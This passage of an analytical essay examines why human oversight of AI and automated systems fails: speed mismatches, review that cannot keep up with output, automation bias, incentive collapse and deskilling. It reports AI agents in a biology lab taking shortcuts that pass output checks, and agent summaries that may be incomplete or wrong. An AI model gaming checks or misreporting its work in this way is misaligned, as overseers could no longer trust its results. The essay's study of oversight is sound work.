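A less skilled reviewer can lower average accuracy and still do more good than harm if she stops sufficiently severe errors. Suppose that of 1,000 outputs, 990 are right, nine contain ordinary errors and one contains a severe error. The reviewer corrects half of all errors but introduces ordinary errors into 5 percent of the right outputs. She therefore spoils about 50 outputs and fixes only four or five ordinary errors, but she also has an even chance of stopping the severe one. Her review does more good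 than harm if the severe error is more than 90 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

This assumes that she is as good at catching severe errors as ordinary ones. If she catches only one in 20, the severe error must do 900 times as much harm. Some severe errors are easy to see, such as a dose of 500 milligrams for a patient who has always taken five. Others, such as a spillway that is slightly too small, look exactly like good work. The reply is strong for errors that are easy to see but weak for those that look like good work, and a supervisor less skilled than the worker is likely to meet more of the latter.

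In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new violent crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Most of the judges were no better at preventing the worst outcomes than at preventing missed hearings. The study also gives little support for keeping a human reviewer to prevent unlawful discrimination, because the weaker judges put so much weight on race.

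A reviewer also has little reason to check carefully when errors are rare. In the discussion reported by Wharton Human AI Research, the economist Gérard Cachon argues that careful inspection becomes more expensive to motivate as AI improves. If carefully checking one output takes effort worth $1 and catches half of the errors, a firm that pays a bonus for each error caught must offer more than $20 when one output in ten is wrong, and more than $2,000 when one in 1,000 is wrong. Fatigue and time pressure can also make the reviewer's task harder.

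Firms can make the most of a weak reviewer by limiting what she can do. If she can only send an output for a second opinion, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of somebody's time but no longer spoils a right answer. The inequality then hardly matters, provided that whoever gives the second opinion can tell that the first output was right. For example, a nurse can usefully question a surgeon's prescription without having the authority to rewrite it.

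### An experiment that would decide

On tasks where the reviewer has to judge the case afresh, the evidence favours Bainbridge's side of the argument. People improved on AI mainly when they were better at the task, and usually lowered its accuracy when they were worse. But the successful judges' results suggest that it matters more for a reviewer to know something relevant that the AI doesn't than to be more skilled overall, which is closer to the two kinds of difficulty in *The Turing Valley*. The evidence also counts against limiting AI by simply giving a person the last word on every decision, whether or not that person knows anything the AI doesn't.

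The claim that checking takes less skill than doing has been tested much less thoroughly. Hotel reviews and bail decisions come with no proof of correctness that a less skilled person could check, so we can learn little from failures on those tasks about how such a person would do with a program and a good set of tests. Wen and colleagues let people run the programs they checked, but they had to think of their own tests.

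A better experiment would start with the four things that *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) lists as necessary for its method: the person's judgement alone, the AI's judgement alone, their judgement together, and the right answer. It would use the same AI throughout and recruit reviewers ranging from better than the AI to much worse. Some reviewers would see only the AI's answer, while others would also get an easy way to check it or some information that the AI lacked. The experimenters would record separately how many errors each group corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. If the less skilled reviewers improved on the AI once they had an easy check, the second position would be right about that kind of work. If they improved on it only when they had extra information, checking would not be the easier skill that Leike hopes it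 is.

The experimenters would also have to plant severe errors. Measuring how often reviewers catch them, to within 5 percentage points, takes about 385 such errors. If one output in 1,000 contained one naturally, reviewers would have to check about 385,000 outputs. The planted errors need to resemble those the AI makes by itself, since reviewers may be good at catching only the kinds of error that an experimenter would think of.

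## What speed and volume do to human review

Most reviewers in those experiments judged one case at a time, with at least a few minutes for each. A supervisor at work may have less than a second to act, or may receive more work in a day than anyone could read in a week. Someone who knows enough to recognise an error can still miss it under either kind of pressure.

### Harm that arrives before anyone can act

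A supervisor can prevent a particular harm only if

time to harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act.

Manheim and Homewood call it a speed mismatch when harm arrives before a supervisor can understand the problem and react, counting from the first sign of trouble that a person could have seen. At the Texas City refinery, the crew had about three hours, plenty of time to notice and act, but they never understood what was wrong. In a car's fuel injection system, harm arrives before a person could notice anything, however well trained.

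The condition applies only to preventing the harm. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers days later, so a later review is good enough if it finds the error and the bank can undo the damage at a reasonable cost.

### Drivers who have to take over

Some cars drive themselves in limited conditions and signal the driver to take over when they can't continue. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from the signal, or from the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the average of the 520 results as 2.72 seconds, during which a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 82 metres.

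The average time drivers took to take control from an automated car ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across different groups. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were probably in no hurry. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. This suggests that practice helps, but drivers whose cars rarely hand over control may go months between takeovers.

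The average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In the 14 studies that gave both figures, the mean was about 12 percent higher than the median, because a few drivers took much longer than the rest. If takeover times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data, then a mean of 2.72 seconds implies that about one driver in 70 needs more than 7 seconds and about one in 600 needs more than 10. Some of these drivers could presumably hurry if they had to, but a driver who had fallen asleep could not. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe limit, partly because a fast response can be a bad one, such as a violent swerve.

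Some cars give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars in situations their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Even the fastest group in the 129 studies took longer than that on average, so a more skilled driver who waited for the warning would hardly have done better. The remedy is an earlier warning or a better lane-keeping system.

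Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over from an automated car better when the warning gives them more time than they need, but worse when it gives them far too much, partly because they may treat an early signal as a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car should predict how long the individual driver will need and add a margin.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

In financial markets, harm can occur within minutes. On May 6, 2010, American share prices, which had already fallen that day, dropped another 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and then mostly recovered. According to the final report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, a fund's program had begun to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at 2:32 p.m., at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs were rapidly trading the same contracts among themselves, which raised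 the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

At 2:45 the futures exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause worked without anyone having to understand the crash. Someone watching share prices might not even have known the current prices. ForexLive (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were at least 5 to 20 seconds late for more than five minutes, starting at 2:44.

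Working out what had happened took much longer. *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (2010) notes that the regulators' staffs published a preliminary report after twelve days. The final report came nearly five months after the crash. The exchanges could undo much of the damage without it by cancelling the more than 20,000 trades made at the most absurd prices.

Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital had 45 minutes to prevent most of its losses from a software failure, but they could not use the time well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, old code on that server began sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. It made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.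 Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's engineers soon knew something was wrong but did not know the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set the old code running there too. Better knowledge of the system might have prevented this mistake. A simple automatic limit on how much the firm could buy or sell would have helped more, because it would have stopped the trading before anyone found the cause. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alarms, and staff did not generally read them.

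### When output outgrows the time to review it

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision for when nothing better is available:

share of errors caught and fixed = coverage × detection × remediation.

Coverage is the share of work that someone reviews. Detection is the share of errors in the reviewed work that the reviewer finds, and remediation is the share of those that someone fixes.

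Suppose a team has just enough time to review everything it produces, finds 60 percent of the errors and fixes 90 percent of those. It catches and fixes 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent of errors. If output rises by 183 percent and review time stays the same, the team can review only 1/2.83, or 35 percent, of its work. The share of errors caught and fixed falls to 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 19 percent.

The number of errors that remain grows even faster, because the output has also grown. If the original output contained 100 errors, 46 remained after review. At the same error rate, the larger output contains 283 errors, and 229 remain, about five times as many. To keep the number at 46, the workers would have to cut their error rate by 80 percent.

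A team that found every error in the 35 percent of output it reviewed would still catch and fix only 32 percent of all errors, short of the old result. But skill could also help people review faster. Reviewers who worked twice as fast and found 80 percent of the errors in the work they reviewed would get back to 51 percent. If output then doubled again, they would fall to 25 percent.

The team could instead skim everything. This is better than reading a third of the work properly if each extra minute spent on a piece of work finds fewer errors than the last. For example, if every minute finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, skimming would catch and fix about 25 percent of errors, compared with 19 percent for careful review of a sample. Skimming is worse when a reviewer has to understand the whole piece before finding any fault in it, as with a long proof.

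Choosing what to review can help more than either. If a program picked out the riskiest 35 percent of the work, and that part contained 80 percent of the errors, reviewing it carefully would catch and fix 43 percent of all errors. This depends on the program recognising risky work, and a reviewing model with the same blind spot as the worker would miss it. Automation could also free up people's time for review, but Chan and colleagues point out that AI researchers might spend that time making systems more capable, which would create more work to oversee.

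### Code review at AI developers

The 183 percent in that example comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI and compared early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code than in early 2024. Contributors whose work showed signs of AI use were submitting 202 percent more.

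Review remained about as common as before for most changes. About 80 percent of accepted changes with no detected AI use had a formal review by another person, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors. Among 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the rate fell below 30 percent.

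By June 2026, however, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36 percent for changes with it. The monthly figures show that reviewers were writing slightly fewer comments on much larger changes. In early 2024 the average reviewed change had about 370 lines and received 1.4 comments. In June 2026 the average was about 600 lines without detected AI use and 770 with it, and both kinds of change received 1.1 comments on average. By Manheim and Homewood's measure, coverage held steady, but detection may have fallen.

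Fewer comments per line do not prove that reviewers missed more errors. The code might have contained fewer errors, or automated reviewers might have taken over the routine comments. The line counts also include software-generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline only as a sign of reduced attention and a reason for an auditor to look more closely at a team's work.

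The figure for bulk accounts needs even more caution. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, and in projects active throughout, it fell to about 40 percent rather than below 30. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by the number of changes they submitted, not by whether they used AI, and did not examine what the changes were. Many could be routine updates. Some AI tools also leave no trace, so the changes without detected AI use surely include some that AI wrote. Developers may also review their private code differently from the code they publish.

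### Watching for something that rarely happens

Even a supervisor with enough time to review work may miss things. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once per second. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, after which the rate changed little. The task took almost no skill, so the decline must have come from reduced attention. Mackworth found that half-hour breaks prevented it.

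Rare errors are also harder to find than common ones, even over short periods. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. So if a worker's error rate falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the reviewer may miss four times as large a share of the remaining errors. Fewer errors get past her in total, but the number falls by less than it would if her detection rate had stayed the same.

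When a machine also offers an answer, people may accept it without looking further, which is called automation bias. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described a simulator experiment in which pilots received a false alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they had said in interviews that they would not do so because of such an alert. In another experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of experience noticed more failures of an automatic system than non-pilots did, but both groups became complacent. Complacency fell when the system's reliability varied over time, presumably because people kept checking.

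Supervisors who accept a machine's answers without testing them collect no evidence about whether it is better than a person, so those who rarely check also have little chance to discover that they should check more. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan showing that a supervisor may never learn which is better.

### Paying someone to pay attention

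An employer could try to get reviewers to check carefully by paying them for accurate work. Gérard Cachon argues that careful checking costs more to motivate as AI improves, based on research with his colleague Hamsa Bastani that Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes. As the AI gets better, a reviewer's own effort affects her results less. If she approves everything, she is right 90 percent of the time when the AI is 90 percent accurate, and 99.9 percent of the time when it is 99.9 percent accurate.

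Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Let p be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, and e the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose her effort costs her e²/2 dollars per output, so each increase in care costs more than the last. If the employer pays her R dollars for every correct output, her expected gain is

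R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2,

which is largest when e = pR. To have her catch half of the errors, the employer must pay $5 per correct output when one output in ten is wrong, and $500 when one in 1,000 is wrong.

Simple payments like this one must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment must grow without limit as errors become rarer. In theory a cleverer rule might cost much less than a simple one, because their lower limit on the payment grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from one in ten to one in 1,000, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

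Their remedy is to plant errors. If the employer puts a known error into 5 percent of outputs and pays a $10 bonus for each one the reviewer catches, then in the same example she would choose e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses would average 25 cents per output. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones. Planted errors should also help with the problem Wolfe and colleagues found, because errors would no longer be so rare. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

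The theorem does not rule out paying the reviewer only for the correct outputs she had rescued, if the employer could identify them. In the example, the bonus for each rescue would have to rise from $5 to $500, but rescues would become 100 times rarer, so the average cost would stay at 25 cents per output. However, the reviewer might wait a long time for a bonus, and the employer would need a reliable way to confirm that her corrections were right.

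Bastani and Cachon expect some employers to delay using better AI, to rely on it without review, or to choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They recommend AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know which tasks to check. That would reduce checking without requiring anyone to be more skilled or better paid.

### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

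AI agents combine these difficulties because they work quickly, take many steps and usually produce something that looks right. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed biologists and computer scientists testing how well agents handle ordinary laboratory analysis. The report describes individual failures in detail but does not measure how common they are.

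In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages those across the group. The agent's results were within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of its output. But when the scientists looked at its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

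Another test involved deciding when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could do a quick check by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot would still look plausible if an agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame. This could happen if the agent moved data between a programming language that numbers the first item in a list 0 and one that numbers it 1, without adjusting for the difference.

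Agents' records are often too long to help reviewers much. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to summarise its own work is quicker, but the summary may be incomplete or wrong.

Passi and Singh think it is even harder to supervise an agent while it works, because the supervisor has to interpret the same mass of information as the agent changes its plan and continues. The scientists they observed instead examined the results and records after each run. That was sensible in a test, where a wrong answer harmed nobody and they could repeat the run. For work that has to be supervised live, Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signs of trouble they can act on rather than everything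 the agent does.

### Which failures more skill would prevent

One way to tell a shortage of skill from a shortage of time is to ask whether the same reviewer would find the error with a whole day to look. A scientist who knew the laboratory's method would probably have spotted the fruit-fly shortcut given time to read the agent's code, but someone who did not know the method could have read the code all day and seen nothing wrong.

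As Manheim and Homewood argue, extra reviewers help with lapses of attention but not with missing knowledge. If each reviewer independently misses 40 percent of errors through lapses, two together miss 16 percent and three miss about 6 percent. An organisation can find out which problem it has by giving the same work to several reviewers separately and comparing their findings. The work needs to include some planted errors, because the comparison can't reveal an error that every reviewer missed.

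Skilled people can also lose track of a particular system. Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of a team whose software tests versions of an AI model and automatically passes on the best one. People have reviewed every change to the code. In an audit of the team's understanding, the leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes unfinished tests from the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished tests, so an unfinished test could come out on top. The team has the skill to understand this code, but AI agents wrote most of it in six weeks, and nobody had learned what that part did. Hiring better programmers would not help unless they had time to read the code.

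For an error like the shifted video frames, an automated test is better than a more skilled reviewer or more time for review. A programmer who knows about the two numbering systems can write a test with a known answer once, and a computer can then run it on every analysis. Only writing the test takes skill, and it works as well on the thousandth analysis as on the first.

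## Whether supervisors keep their skill once the work is automated

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine now does the work that taught it. For example, a programmer who thinks to test for shifted video frames may well have learned about the two numbering systems by making the mistake herself. If AI agents write all the code from now on, her successor may never make that mistake and learn from it. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running plants by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

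### Experts, novices and a rising standard

Automation can leave supervisors without enough skill in three ways. Experts can get out of practice, novices may never learn the work, and supervision can require more skill as the system improves.

A simple model shows how these differ. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose a person's skill decays by 10 percent a year, and full-time practice restores 10 points a year, which holds an expert at 100. If p is the share of full practice that a person still gets, then

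next year's skill = 0.9 × this year's skill + 10p.

| Years | Expert, a fifth of the practice | Novice, full practice | Novice, a fifth of the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 67 | 41 | 8 |
| 10 | 48 | 65 | 13 |
| 20 | 30 | 88 | 18 |
| Long run | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Ten years after the work is automated, an expert who is out of practice is still far better at it than someone who joined as a novice when the automation began. A firm with plenty of experienced staff might therefore notice little loss of skill until they retire.

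If supervising the machine takes a skill of 60, the expert falls below that level in the seventh year. If the required skill also rises by three points a year, the expert falls below it in the fifth year.

The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that the skill required of supervisors is rising. It notes that the best AI model answered 39 percent of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly in late 2023 and about 94 percent in 2026, compared with about 65 percent for human experts. These scores show how much the systems have improved, but not how hard their remaining mistakes are to spot. A better reason to expect the required skill to rise is that reviewers must be more discerning when the work is more accurate, or they will make it worse.

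The model treats skill as one thing that fades at one rate. Research on pilots suggests that this is wrong.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot how to steer, turned off. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

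The pilots could still handle the aircraft well. When they flew the arrival on basic instruments, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10 percent of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and abandoned landing by radio beacon without a significant error. Seven misjudged when they had to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

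The researchers also disabled the warnings for faulty instruments. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off. Five of those 12 had never checked the other altimeters, which were working. These pilots noticed the problem but were much weaker at finding the cause and intervening, which are the next steps of a supervisor's job.

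Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so some may never have been good at these tasks. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that found a similar pattern. Pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their skill at the controls but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the aircraft's position. In the model, if a skill fades by 2 percent a year instead of 10, it would still be at 92 after five years with a fifth of the practice.

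The pilots whose thoughts wandered most from the flight also made the most navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work closely, though easily distracted people might make more errors anyway. If Casner and colleagues are right, following the work closely is a form of practice, and two people who watch the same machine for ten years could end up with very different skills depending on how much attention they pay.

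Pilots did worse at basic flying in an earlier study. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments in a simulator, and their average grades were significantly below the US standard for airline pilots. About three quarters had said they practised these skills often. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, so they may have missed flying that was safe but poor.

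Regulators have responded mostly with non-binding advice. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that airlines identify opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on normal flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. It encourages practice on normal flights "when feasible" in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but wants airlines to consider the weather, traffic and the crew's experience first. It also reports that some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing.

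### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

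Lack of practice can hardly explain the decline, since the doctors were doing only 18 percent fewer examinations without AI than before. If AI caused the decline, it must have changed how they looked at the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it.

The decline may have had another cause. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, below the rate before AI arrived, though that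 difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients would lower the detection rate both with and without AI, while a habit of relying on AI should mainly lower the rate without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial in Norway in which 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Over 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

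| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group showed no significant change. The less experienced group did better while they had AI, but once they stopped using it, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients.

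The Norwegian trial did not directly replicate the Polish study. It tested doctors after AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so both results could be right if the effect is temporary. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may never have relied on it. The less experienced group might have improved without AI during the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, so their flat result could hide some lost learning.

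A third study also found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on work by Okumura and colleagues, describes three years of AI use at a single centre. Detection without AI held steady among the weaker doctors and improved among those who were already skilled. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

On this evidence, a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists looks less likely than the Polish result first suggested. A temporary drop while doctors get used to AI is still plausible, and it would matter whenever the system was unavailable.

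### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence on people who are still learning is stronger, because it includes a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. All then took a quiz without AI.

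The group with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The quiz tested the skills that Shen and Tamkin consider most important for supervising AI-written code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. The gap between people who had worked with AI and those who hadn't was largest in finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

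How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users by what they did.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
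| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69 percent, close to the 67 percent that PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* gives for those without AI. But they chose these habits themselves, so the people who ask about concepts may already be better at learning.

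The trial also lasted only about an hour, and the programmers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn. They might have caught up after a month of using the library. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, to reduce learning more.

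Experienced programmers may also be getting out of practice. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Nobody knows how common this is or how it affects people's skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that AI companies' usage data show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they could do those tasks alone. Controlled experiments test unaided ability, but only for small groups in particular settings.

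### Where the next supervisors come from

Most experienced reviewers begin as juniors, so a fall in junior hiring now would leave fewer people who can review work in ten years. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published an analysis of payroll records for millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University found that junior employment also fell at American firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not. This was mainly because the adopting firms hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

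Other evidence suggests no effect or a different cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. In the United States, job advertisements for programmers were already falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as interest rates rose and technology firms ended the rapid hiring of the pandemic years. The Stanford team partly addressed this objection by controlling for changes that affected whole firms, but a firm that needs to save money may cut junior posts first, with or without AI. All of this research uses data from 2025 or earlier, so it does not measure the effect of the much more capable agents that came later.

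If 13 percent fewer people entered a trade in 2026, about 13 percent fewer would have ten years' experience in 2036, assuming the same share stayed. Firms could probably manage that, especially if AI reduced the work people had to review. How much juniors practice in those ten years could matter much more. In the model, a novice reaches a skill level of 65 after ten years of full practice but only 13 with a fifth as much practice, so a firm could keep hiring at the old rate and still run short of reviewers.

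Heavy use of AI may not even help juniors in the short run. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code once they lost access, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Randomised trials have generally found the opposite for juniors, so the effect may depend on the task or on how people use the tool.

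Firms have little reason to solve the problem on their own. A firm that pays a junior to learn slowly, by doing work that an AI could do in minutes, may lose her to a competitor that trained nobody. Each firm can plan to hire experienced people from elsewhere, but this fails if every firm does it.

### Practice, tests and tutors

In the model, a person's skill eventually settles at the share of practice that remains. Working one day a week without the machine would therefore keep skill at only 20, unless an hour of deliberate practice taught more than an hour of ordinary work. To keep skill at 60, an hour of deliberate practice would have to teach three times as much as an hour of ordinary work.

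A simulator might achieve that, because an instructor can put more failures into one afternoon than a pilot would meet in years. But the pilots in the 747 experiment who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in training handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar faults. This agrees with Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, and suggests that instructors should keep changing the faults. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that Sunjoo Advani, who surveyed just over 20 airlines on manual flying, thinks simulators are too forgiving and can't reproduce the fatigue, surprise and unpredictable traffic of a real flight.

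Practising on real work is more realistic, but it can lead to worse care for patients. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found an adenoma in 29 more patients per thousand on days with AI than on days without it. Some of that difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, patients examined on practice days would be more likely to have an adenoma missed. The Polish doctors were already alternating between days with and without AI, so if AI did cause their decline, regular work without it was not enough to prevent the decline.

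Voluntary practice may also miss the people who need it most. One respondent to Advani's survey said that less experienced pilots fly by hand less often than experienced ones. Others said that pilots avoid it because their airline's monitoring software might record a deviation. An airline could deal with this by not judging individual pilots on data from practice flights, as long as it still investigated anything dangerous.

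Unaided tests can show who has lost a skill, though they do not restore it. People seem to be poor judges of their own skill loss, as the 30 pilots with low grades show, and 30 percent of the airlines in Advani's survey admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Comprehension audits would apply the same idea to AI research. But someone has to make sure that people take the tests without help. In an early pilot study for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot study despite an explicit warning.

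The most attractive remedy is to use AI as a tutor, because people could keep much of its help while they learn. The results of the programmers who asked for explanations offer some support for this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but it compared only six people, too few to rule out a difference in talent. In the larger Norwegian trial, AI improved beginners' results only while it was on.

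A system that marks a growth as soon as it appears gives the trainee the answer. A tutor could instead wait until the trainee had finished looking, then show what he had missed. Fan proposes experiments that would compare these kinds of help by giving different people answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work, and later testing what each can do alone.

### Which skills a supervisor can do without

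Some lost skills aren't worth saving. Many adults are slow at long division because they use calculators, and this does little harm. A calculator correctly computes whatever its user types, so the likely mistakes are choosing the wrong calculation or misplacing a decimal point. To catch those, the user needs to know what to calculate and roughly how big the answer should be, and neither requires long division.

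Similar reasoning applies to other work. Shen and Tamkin think programmers will have less need to remember the exact form of a command, because AI can supply it, and more need to find errors and understand design. An airline pilot may have to take over, so he can't give up flying by hand. But the 747 experiment suggests that this skill fades slowly and that extra practice should go first to navigation and diagnosis. An engineer who approves a spillway never has to take over from the program that designed it, so she can forget how to do the calculation by hand if she still knows which floods the program should have considered and what a reasonable answer looks like.

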